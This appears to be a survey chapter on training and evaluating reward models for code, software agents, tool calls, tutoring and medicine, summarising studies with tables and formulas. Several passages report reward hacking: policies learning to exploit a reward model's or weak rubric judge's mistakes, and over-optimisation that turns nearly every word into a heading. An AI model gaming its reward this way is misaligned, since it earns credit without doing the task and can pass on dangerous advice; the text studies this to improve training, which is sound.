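A reward model can be useful in best-of-N selection because it doesn't need tests for the new question. The reward model didn't have this advantage in Zeng and colleagues' reinforcement learning, because every training question had tests. They trained policies on the hardest quarter of their questions, once with the reward model's score as the reward and once with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average benchmark score before and after training.

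| Starting policy | Before training | Reward from tests | Reward from AceCodeRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 50.9 | 51.5 |

The differences of 0.6 points in the lower two rows are too small to favour either method. The 3.2-point difference for the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, deserves more weight. Training with the reward model raised the policy's HumanEval score from 61.6% to 83.5%, nearly as high as training with the tests did. On one of the main parts of BigCodeBench, which has more complex tasks, training with the reward model lowered the score from 45.8% to 41.9%, while training with the tests raised it to 48.6%.

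Zeng and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to produce programs that the reward model overrated. The training pairs may have contributed, since all their programs came from the Instruct model and a base model writes code differently. The pairs also left out programs that passed no tests, so the reward model was trained on little code that does not run.

*CodeScaler* addresses these weaknesses. It took its training pairs from programs that a policy wrote during an earlier round of reinforcement learning with tests, so they included both poor early attempts and better later ones. It also added programs that solved a different problem and labelled them as worse, to train the reward model to take the question into account.

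During reinforcement learning, a parser checks each program's syntax before the reward model sees it. A test would reject broken code automatically, but a reward model may give it a high score if it looks plausible. Broken code gets a reward of 0, and valid code with raw score $z$ gets

$$f(z)=\ln(1+e^{z})$$

which is always positive. This step is necessary because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. A valid program with a raw score of −2 would otherwise earn less than broken code, whereas the formula gives it about 0.13.

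Reinforcement learning on DeepCoder with tests as the reward raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on four coding benchmarks from 25.0% to 37.0%. Training with AceCodeRM-7B instead raised it to 33.2%, and training with the new reward model raised it to 38.6%. The 14-billion-parameter policy reached 39.1% with tests, 38.2% with AceCodeRM-7B and 43.4% with the new reward model. A reward model can therefore do better than good tests on the same questions. However, the comparison favors the new reward model, because its training pairs came from a full round of reinforcement learning with tests on the same collection. It had already been trained on correct and incorrect solutions to those problems, while the policy trained with tests had no comparable preparation.

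### Scoring the work of a software agent

A software agent works in a code repository, where it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, then submits its changes as a patch. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that people have checked. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that failed before the patch and should now pass. In training datasets, such tests are often too specific, and some are unrelated to the issue the agent was asked to fix.

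Shum and colleagues ran several models as agents on tasks from four collections and recorded more than 400,000 trajectories. After they removed incomplete trajectories and those with faulty commands, about 100,000 remained. They labelled each one by its test result and discarded tasks that no agent had solved, reasoning that the cause was probably an unfair test or a vague description. They trained a model to read a trajectory and its patch and answer yes or no to whether the agent had resolved the request. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time.

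The score $r$ is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of the two answers, so 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" give a score of 0.75.

Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts per task raised the share of solved tasks from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. The best competing method, which ranked the same attempts by running tests, reached 54.6% and 67.6%. It did not use the benchmark's hidden tests, which would have identified every passing attempt.

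A longer context limit accounts for part of the improvement. Most earlier reward models for agents could process about 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the trajectories fit within that limit. A correct trajectory over the limit would get no score, so the selector could never choose it. Raising the limit to 256,000 tokens allowed the model to score every trajectory and increased the share of tasks solved after selection from 67.4% to 74.4%.

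The amount of training data mattered too. Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes made worse choices as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a failed attempt that the model badly overrates. Models trained on more than about 20,000 trajectories generally made better choices when given more candidates. Increasing the training set from 25,000 to 100,000 trajectories improved selection little but separated the scores of successful and failed attempts more clearly. Two earlier reward models for agents were trained on only about 2,600 and 3,300 trajectories.

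Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successful to failed trajectories while keeping the total constant. For Qwen3-Coder-Flash, two successes per failure gave 62.0% after selection, and one success per eight failures gave 60.2%. The choice between these ratios made little difference to selection, but the reward models' scores were very different.

*SWE-World* (2026) suggests that the form of a reward model's output matters for agents as it does for mathematics. Its reward model writes a predicted test report before judging a patch. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised the share of solved tasks from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier reward models that output only a score reached 59.4% and 59.6%. One earlier model, with 14 billion parameters, stopped improving after about five attempts, and the other, with 32 billion, fluctuated after three. The model that writes reports also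 has 32 billion parameters, so size may explain part of its lead over the smaller model.

### Equally good at selection, very different in training

The main finding of Shum and colleagues comes from comparing two small-scale reward models, A and B. Choosing attempts with A raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 points, and choosing with B raised it by 4.5. When each model supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, performance improved steadily with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

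For example, suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, two of them correct. One reward model gives the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.8 and the incorrect ones 0.3 and 0.1. A second, less accurate model gives the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.2 and the incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.5. Best-of-N selection picks the same correct attempt with either model because only the top score counts, but reinforcement learning uses all four scores. The second model's scores average 0.55, so GRPO would encourage the incorrect attempt scored 0.6 and discourage the correct one scored 0.2.

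AUC, short for area under the curve, measures this kind of error. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt $\tau_+$ scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one $\tau_-$:

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(r(\tau_+)>r(\tau_-)\big)$$

A perfect ordering has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5. In the example, both models choose the same attempt, but the more accurate one has an AUC of 1 and the other has an AUC of 0.5.

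Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the scores can be read as probabilities. One sorts $n$ attempts into bins by score, compares each bin's average score with the share of its attempts that are correct, and averages the gaps according to bin size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin, $\text{acc}$ is the share of its attempts that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is their average score. Shum and colleagues used $M=10$ bins. For example, a reward model might give 60 of 100 attempts a score of 0.9 and the other 40 a score of 0.2. If 36 of the 60 are correct, the gap between accuracy and average score in that bin is 0.3. If 10 of the 40 are correct, the gap is 0.05. The ECE is then $0.6\times0.3+0.4\times0.05=0.20$.

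A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. Calibration also explains how changing the ratio of successes to failures in the training data affected the scores. For Qwen3-Coder-Max, training on two successes per failure gave an ECE of 0.121, while training on eight failures per success gave 0.541. This may be because the reward model learns how common success is in its training data. With eight failures per success, 11% of the training trajectories are successful, but this policy solves 67% of its tasks. The 56-point difference is close to the measured error. This explanation is incomplete, since a ratio of one to two gave worse calibration than one to four.

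The experiment is less clear than it seems about whether AUC or calibration matters for reinforcement learning. Both models trained on 20,000 trajectories, but A's data had two successes per failure and came from several policies and collections, while B's had four failures per success and came from one outside model and one collection. A was better on both AUC and calibration, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused B's collapse.

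Shum and colleagues support their view with a derivation, arguing that a perfectly calibrated reward model gives, on average, the same policy update as the true labels. This cannot hold in general. If the policy succeeds 67% of the time, a reward model that scores every attempt 0.67 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and it provides no training signal to favor one attempt over another.

Poor calibration can also be harmless. Halving all the scores would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged. It also wouldn't change the training update when the reward model is the only source of reward, because the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's spread. The damage must come from scores that are in the wrong order or unevenly distorted. A high ECE may often accompany these faults without causing the damage.

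Shum and colleagues computed AUC over all 16,000 attempts at the 500 tasks, so it includes comparisons between attempts at different tasks. A reward model could get an AUC above 0.5 just by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks, a shortcut that pairing within a question removes. A developer choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning would do better to compute AUC within each task and average the results.

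### Adding the score to the test result

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues kept the tests and added the score of their final reward model, SWE-RM:

$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}1+r & \text{if the patch passes the tests}\\ -0.5+r & \text{if the agent did not finish}\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Since the reward model's score $r$ lies between 0 and 1, a passing attempt receives a total reward between 1 and 2, and a finished but failing one receives between 0 and 1. However wrong the score is, it cannot rank a failing attempt above a passing one. It only affects the order of attempts with the same test result. Calibration matters more here than when the score is used alone, because the score's range determines how much it counts relative to the fixed amounts.

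Adding the reward model's score to the test result helps most when every attempt in a group gets the same test result. Shum and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per task. If each had a 5% chance of success, all 16 would fail 44% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from that group using the tests alone. With the score added, it can still learn from the difference between attempts that nearly worked and those that were far from correct.

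A policy trained with a reward combining SWE-RM and test results solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. Training with SWE-RM alone made faster progress at first but levelled off at a weaker result, probably because nothing corrected SWE-RM's mistakes. The three-point gain is only 15 of 500 tasks, and much of it could be due to chance. The results on four other benchmarks (in per cent) make the advantage more credible.

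| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The reward model in the last row was trained on 5,000 trajectories and was about as good at selection as the alternative. A team that had checked only selection could have deployed it and lost a third to a half of the performance that test results alone would have given.

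The policy itself may be able to provide this finer ranking without a separate reward model. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the policy compare its own trajectories and uses those preferences to refine the test-based reward. This avoids training and running a second model, but it only helps if the policy's comparisons are accurate enough.

### Tool calls and partial credit

Agents also call tools, such as a flight-booking service, using a function name and a set of arguments. A developer can grade a call by comparing it with a reference call, but an all-or-nothing comparison would give a call with one wrong date the same score as a completely wrong request. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used a rule that gives partial credit.

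A response scores 0 if it makes the wrong number of calls or repeats a call exactly. Otherwise, each reference call gets the score of its best match among the response's calls to the same function. A match's score is the number of identical arguments divided by the number of distinct argument names across the two calls. The response's score is the average over the reference calls.

Partial credit can penalize harmless differences as well as real mistakes. Suppose the reference call books a flight from Oslo to Rome on 3 May, and the response books the same route on 5 May and adds "economy" as the class. Two of the four arguments used across the two calls match, so the response scores 0.5. The extra argument lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.5, even if economy is the default and specifying it changes nothing.

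Li and colleagues had five models respond to tasks from seven public datasets. They dropped tasks that every model got fully right, since these yield no pairs, and tasks that no model got fully right, since the reference answer might be wrong. Any two responses to the same task could form a pair if their scores differed. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they deliberately kept pairs with small score differences as well as large ones. They then chose 30,000 of these pairs, balancing the source datasets and the sizes of the score differences and giving priority to tasks with many calls and arguments.

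The ToolRM reward models read two responses, reason about them and choose the better one, and they are trained with a reward for correct choices. This method replaced an earlier attempt that trained the reward model to predict each response's score. That model learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

On a test of 2,983 response pairs, ToolRM's training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.6% to 71.9%. Claude 4 Sonnet, a far larger commercial model, scored 64.2%. Replacing balanced sampling of the training pairs with random sampling lowered ToolRM's accuracy to 67.2%, so the choice of pairs accounted for a good part of the improvement. Because random sampling also produced simpler tasks, the experiment cannot separate the effect of balance from that of difficulty. Accuracy peaked at 30,000 training pairs and fell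 at 40,000, because the extra pairs came from easier tasks.

An existing general-purpose reward model that gives each response a single score reached 71.2% on the same test, almost as high as ToolRM. The scoring rule favoured it somewhat, because a judge that compares two responses had to pick the better one in both orders in which they were shown. Independent guesses would get 25% of pairs right under that rule, while random scores would rank 50% correctly. On the hardest part of the test, which involves conversations with several turns, the general model scored 61.2% and ToolRM 52.1%. A good general reward model may already do much of what a specialised one can, and a developer should check this before collecting new data.

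The practical gains were also smaller than you might expect from the accuracy figures. Using ToolRM to choose among 16 responses on another benchmark improved accuracy by 3.2 points over taking a single response, but by only 1.3 points over using the same judge before training. ToolRM's written comments were more useful. A model that revised its calls in response to them gained 11.4 points, two points more than with the untrained judge's comments, which were about three times as long.

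### When the reward model adds something to its tests

If reliable tests are available and quick to run, a reward model does little to help identify which programs pass. It has to help by scoring answers to questions that have no tests, or by ranking programs that have the same test result.

To measure the value of scoring problems that have no tests, *CodeScaler* expanded the training set from 24,000 problems to 44,000 and used only a reward model's scores as the reward. With CodeScaler's own reward model, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 39.6%, about one point more than with the original 24,000 problems. With AceCodeRM-7B, the larger set gave 32.4%, slightly below the 33.2% from the smaller one. Adding problems without tests helps only if the reward model can grade them well enough, and even then the gain here was modest.

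On two large collections with automatically generated tests, the *CodeScaler* reward model, which was trained on verified tests, beat the collections' own tests by 1.7 and 0.6 points for the smaller policy and by 1.7 and 2.2 points for the larger. But the larger policy gained more, 4.2 points, on the collection with verified tests, where the labels had less room to improve. Better labels therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The reward model's finer ranking probably matters as well, as it did for software agents.

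Some tasks have no natural test. For computer use, where an agent operates ordinary desktop programs, a person often has to write a script that checks whether the task was done. *RLAnything* (2026), which improves the reward model alongside the policy, trained an agent with scores for individual steps and no scripts. It reports that this worked better than training on the scripts' results. Step scores give the policy more feedback than a single result at the end, so a fairer comparison would also include training on both together.

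Another option is to improve the tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write tests for a software issue, rewarding tests that capture the faulty behaviour and distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. Unlike a reward model's score, running such a test gives developers evidence they can inspect. However, running it takes time and requires a working copy of the software.

The most serious doubt is whether this works well outside benchmarks. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 150,000 stretches of work by a coding agent for real users, each running from a user's request until the agent said it had finished. They measured success by whether the project accepted the code and by code survival, the fraction of the agent's lines that remained in the final accepted change.

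Reward models trained only on benchmark trajectories had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48 on these outcomes, so their scores were no better than chance. Part of the difficulty is that a user may rewrite good code for reasons unrelated to its quality. These reward models may also have had less training data than SWE-RM. Still, the results provide no evidence that what the models learned from tests applied to ordinary use.

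Only 4% of the stretches of work had a code-survival label, too few to train on alone. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model label every stretch for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, misunderstood instructions and user frustration, and trained a reward model to predict these along with success. Training on data from real use helped on SWE-bench, where using this model to choose among eight attempts did 15.9 points better than choosing at random, measured on the attempts where the choice could change the result. Training on benchmark data alone did not help with real use.

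## What can be done when answers in the domain cannot be graded automatically?

A tutor's hint, a legal opinion and most medical advice have no answer key or test suite. Training a reward model requires only a label for which of two responses is better, so developers in these fields need another source for that label. Researchers have tried using old expert ratings, responses deliberately made worse, ordinary web text, which of two language models is stronger, and written criteria.

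### Reusing expert ratings

Some fields have a small benchmark in which people rated responses. MRBench contains 192 conversations in which a pupil makes a mathematical mistake, with about 1,600 replies from human tutors and language models. Annotators rated every reply on eight points, such as whether it locates the mistake, offers guidance and makes the next step clear. These ratings don't determine which reply is better overall, since one may locate the mistake while another gives better guidance.

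Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, combined the ratings into a weighted sum:

$$s(y)=\sum_{d=1}^{8}w_d\,a_d(y)$$

Here $a_d(y)$ is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how well reply $y$ did on point $d$. The weights are 1 each for locating the mistake, guidance and coherence; 0.5 each for recognising that there is a mistake and making the next step clear; 0.25 each for keeping the answer back and sounding human; and 0.05 for tone. An earlier project weighted all eight points equally, which produced many ties. Ranking the replies to each conversation by their weighted sums gave 2,979 preference pairs for training.

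These labels are valid only if the weighted sum ranks replies as a good judge of teaching would. The weights were the researchers' guess after reading the conversations, so they asked four annotators with degrees in computer science or language processing to compare replies directly. When two scores differed by more than half a point, the annotators agreed with the ranking 88% of the time. When the scores were closer, they also agreed less with one another.

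Better weights would not fix every error. In one conversation, a pupil gave 99 as the value of 6 × 9 + 2. A reply that explained the order of operations got full marks on all eight points and scored 4.55. The reply "Great try! What was your first step?" scored 3.30, partly because it did not locate the mistake. The annotators preferred the question because it led the pupil towards the mistake step by step, which the benchmark does not rate. No set of positive weights can put this reply first, because the other reply scored at least as high on every point.

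Petukhova and Kochmar therefore asked the annotators to discuss what mattered to them, and had Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial language model, use those criteria to improve weak replies and worsen good ones, changing one respect at a time. After the researchers cut back an oversized group of easy comparisons, 11,346 synthetic pairs remained. They then trained three small reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss and tested them on 414 pairs labelled by people. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly.

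| Training pairs | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the ratings | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| Synthetic | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| Both | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Ratings, plus replies improved to target the misconception | 74 | 69 | 68 |
| Ratings, plus replies improved to locate the mistake | 74 | 70 | 70 |

An 8-billion-parameter general reward model from the Skywork series scored 64% on the same pairs. The 74% result is probably too optimistic. Only one of the three starting models reached it, and the researchers found it by adding different groups of synthetic pairs to the rating pairs and comparing the results on the test set. Some of these mixtures scored as low as 67%. With 414 test pairs, chance alone can easily move a score by two points. About 70% is a safer estimate, which would still be a good result for models this small.

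The choice of test also matters. On pairs that compare an expert teacher's reply with a novice's, both the best new model and an earlier tutoring model scored 83%, but the earlier model scored only 69% on the human-labelled pairs. Novices often give generic replies such as "try again", so recognising the expert is much easier than choosing between two reasonable hints.

### Damaging a good response

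A developer who has good responses but no poor ones can generate the poor ones. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, took 20,582 requests from real users and had a language model answer each one. They then had the model write a related but different request and answer it well, and used that answer as the worse response to the original request. For example, if a user asks how to sort a list of names by surname, a clear explanation of how to sort by first name is fluent and on topic but does not answer the question.

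The label is right only if altering the request changes what the best answer is. Requests for "the causes of inflation" and "the main causes of inflation" could have the same best answer, and the label would then mark one good response as worse than another.

Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train a judge that writes out its reasoning. They sampled 15 judgements of each pair, kept one whose verdict matched the label, and dropped the pair if none did. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the kept judgements, used the improved judge to produce new ones, and went through this cycle five times. The filter is weak protection against wrong labels, because one mistaken judgement is enough to keep a mislabelled pair. If the judge errs 10% of the time and its judgements are independent, a mislabelled pair is kept with probability $1-0.9^{15}$, or 79%.

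The judge's RewardBench score nevertheless rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same model reached 85.6% after training on HelpSteer2, a collection of about 10,000 human annotations. Most of the improvement was in difficult chat requests and safety. In the reasoning category, the score rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, while training on the human annotations raised it to 86.7%.

Wang and colleagues also compared two sources of labels: altered requests and an answer key. After one round of training, the judge scored 83.5% overall with pairs from altered requests and 79.3% with pairs from the GSM8K answer key. The answer key did better only in reasoning (83.0% against 81.6%). For training a general judge, varied requests with less certain labels may well be more useful than certain labels in a single subject.

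Training improved the judge's agreement with people on one test and hardly changed it on another. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, ordered by human ratings, the judge's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations for which people chose the better response, it matched their choices 77.8% of the time before training and 78.9% after. The larger J1 judge, whose training pairs also came mostly from altered requests, gained similarly little on human-judged pairs.

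Petukhova and Kochmar's synthetic pairs are a more controlled version of the method, since Claude usually changed only one aspect of a reply. Two annotators checked samples of the pairs and agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels. This agreement does not show that the pairs are useful for training, because an artificial flaw may be easier to spot than a natural one. Both mixtures that reached 74% used improved versions of weak replies rather than spoiled versions of good ones.

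### Continuing a passage of ordinary text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, did without requests and responses altogether. They cut mathematical web pages into passages of 1,536 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The first 512 tokens of a passage served as the prompt and the remaining 1,024 as the better response. The worse responses were the continuations of the other passages in the same training batch. For a batch of $B$ passages with prompts $x_i$ and continuations $y_i$, the loss is

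$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i)-r(x_i,y_j)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over every comparison in the batch. A batch of 32 passages provides 992 comparisons, so the method needs little text. The training set was 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 passages. Fan and colleagues also added a small penalty on large scores to keep scores near zero.

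The method assumes that a model trained to recognise the real continuation of a text will also recognise a good answer. The labels nearly always match a prompt to its real continuation, but they don't directly measure quality. If a web page solves an equation incorrectly, the incorrect solution is still labelled as the better response. Training also never compares correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which best-of-N selection has to do.

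Training on this text raised the score of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B by up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, and by up to 16.1 points on the benchmark's mathematics questions. Before training, when the output layer still had random weights, such models averaged about 26%, roughly what guessing among four responses would give. The trained model reached 36.2%. A larger model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 57.0% on RewardBench 2 and 73.8% on the original RewardBench, still far below the best reward models trained on curated preferences.

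Fan and colleagues then used their reward models to choose among up to 32 solutions to each GSM8K problem. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the solutions, the trained reward model's peak accuracy over all candidate counts was about five points higher than the untrained model's. Without the penalty on large scores, the gain was 2.8 points, and accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, eventually below that of choosing at random. Skywork reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs did better in most comparisons, but the Qwen-based model beat at least one of them in several tests, including some on competition mathematics.

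Training the reward model on web text added little to the reinforcement learning results. With the trained Qwen-based reward model supplying the rewards, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH. When Fan and colleagues used the same reward model before it had trained on any web text, the policy still reached 39.9%, so about 13 of the 15 points did not depend on that training. Across two policies and two benchmarks, the trained reward model beat the untrained one by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

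Harder comparisons produced a much larger gain. When Fan and colleagues cut passages only at the ends of sentences, the gain on RewardBench 2 fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They explain that this rule discarded many neighbouring passages, so the wrong continuations came from unrelated pages and were easy to reject. When cuts could fall anywhere, many of the wrong continuations came from the same page as the right one.

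Using raw text saves a lot of money compared with expert labour, but little compared with having another language model label the data. Fan and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could write and label all the pairs in ten public preference datasets, about 850,000 in total, for roughly $5,700. A better reason to use raw text is that the labels don't depend on another model's judgments.

### Preferring the stronger model's response

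Benchmarks can also rank the language models that write the responses. If one model scores higher than another on many benchmarks, a developer can label its response to each prompt as the better one, including for prompts whose answers cannot be graded automatically.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used model size as the measure of strength. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answer the prompts used for Tülu 3, and always labelled the larger model's response as better. The larger model averages 57.5% on 11 benchmarks and the smaller one 45.8%, so ranking them by benchmark results would have given the same labels. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy on these pairs with DPO raised its average from 57.2% to 63.4%. The original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0%, but used responses from much larger models and cost about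 $10,000 to label with GPT-4o.

Neither Qwen model was clearly stronger than the policy, and the smaller one was much weaker. The policy must therefore have learned from the difference between the two responses, which Geng and colleagues call the delta, rather than by copying the better one. They tested this with a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of section headings in bold type. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 on average. They trained it in several ways on responses with two or three headings:

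| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Only the preference for more headings increased their number, and it did so far beyond anything in the training data. The policy turned nearly every word into a heading, which shows the risk of over-optimisation.

A more realistic control used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 63.9% on eight benchmarks. Training it to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised the average to 64.3%. Reversing the preference labels lowered it to 63.2%, and training the model to imitate its own responses lowered it to 62.7%. The differences are small but in the expected order.

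Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. Let the unit vector $\theta^*$ represent the correct classifier, and let $\hat\theta_c$ and $\hat\theta_r$ be unit vectors for the stronger and weaker teachers. If $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles between the teachers and the correct vector, then

$$\langle\hat\theta_c-\hat\theta_r,\;\theta^*\rangle=\alpha_c-\alpha_r>0$$

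The difference between the teachers therefore points partly in the right direction even when both are poor, and errors they share cancel out. The remaining errors can still push the student in the wrong direction if they align with the student's own errors, but this rarely happens when the vectors have many dimensions. A language model is far more complicated than a linear classifier, so the proof explains how the method could work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

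The only assumption is that the stronger model writes the better response more often than not. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, its labels agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave almost the same average, 62.9%. Agreement with people could be considerably lower. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 matches human annotators only about 65% of the time. If both figures applied to these pairs and the disagreements were independent, the size rule would match people about 59% of the time.

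The method failed when both responses came from much stronger models. The same 8-billion-parameter policy got worse when it was trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO made both responses less likely, even though both were better than what the policy normally wrote.

These experiments trained policies directly, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward models. A reward model could learn to recognize which of the two models wrote a response by its style instead of judging its quality, so a developer would need to check it on pairs of responses written by the same model.

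### Grading against written criteria

The remaining option is to break "good" down into smaller questions that a language model can answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read a question with its reference answer and write a rubric, a list of criteria for that question alone. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checks a response against the list. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

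$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In another version, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. Neither version uses a trained reward model, but a developer could use the scores to label preference pairs to train one.

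One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. A response that recommends the full 780 can still earn 1.0 for applying the formula, 0.7 for using the patient's data correctly and 0.3 for interpreting the acidity correctly, which gives a reward of 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. Another important criterion requires the steps of the calculation followed by the safer dose. A careless judge might accept the steps alone, which would raise the reward for this dangerous advice to 0.51.

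The method depends on the criteria covering what matters and on the judge applying them correctly. Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards by training a separate 7-billion-parameter policy with each and testing the policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, without criteria | 23.9 |
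| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Criteria written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8 |
| Criteria written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

A language model that was given a reference answer wrote grading criteria about as useful as those written by people. When the model had no reference answer, using its criteria worked hardly better than giving the judge the reference answer directly, which suggests that much of the expertise came from the reference answers.

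GPT-4o-mini produced these test scores and was also the judge in training, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored well on the test too. To measure how much this matters, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up also from Scale AI, trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three much stronger models check the results. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to count as met and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

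The judge made errors much like the one in the bicarbonate example. In 36% of the cases, it accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In others, it gave credit for claims that the response only implied, or for material that was only on the right topic. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge reached 31.6% by the end of training and was still improving.

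A stronger judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even with the stronger judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while the same kind of models grading without it preferred the policy from before training. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including particular content, so adding more claims raised the score. Researchers have begun to look for remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins.

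Writing good criteria still takes a lot of expert work. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* (PRBench) has 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks, and 182 professionals wrote its 19,356 criteria. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, with weights from −10 for harmful advice to +10. A separate group of experts checked the criteria and endorsed 93.9% of them. A judge can apply the finished criteria to any number of responses to the same task, whereas a human preference comparison covers only two, but each new task needs new criteria.

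The judge for PRBench, the model o4-mini, agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (79.6%). That is as good as one can reasonably ask of a judge, but it still means about three disagreements on a task with 16 criteria. A small difference between two scores is therefore poor evidence that one response is better, and a developer making preference pairs should require a wide gap. *R2-Write (2026)* reports about 90% agreement on writing tasks, but its experts were reviewing the judge's marks and reasons, which makes it easier to agree.

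Language models cannot yet take over writing criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compiled 1,147 difficult response pairs with criteria written by experts, and found that judges did considerably worse with criteria written by models than with the experts' criteria. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that models capture the general intention of human-written rubrics but miss much of the clinical detail.

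### Human judgement that goes unmentioned

All of these methods depend on human judgement, even when a developer describes the labels as automatic. Model-written criteria probably involve the most undisclosed judgement, because reference answers supply much of their content and the models that write and apply them have usually been trained on human feedback. *OpenRubrics* (2025), which does train a reward model, derives its criteria from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and keeps only those that reproduce the known preference. PRBench involves just as much human judgement but discloses it.

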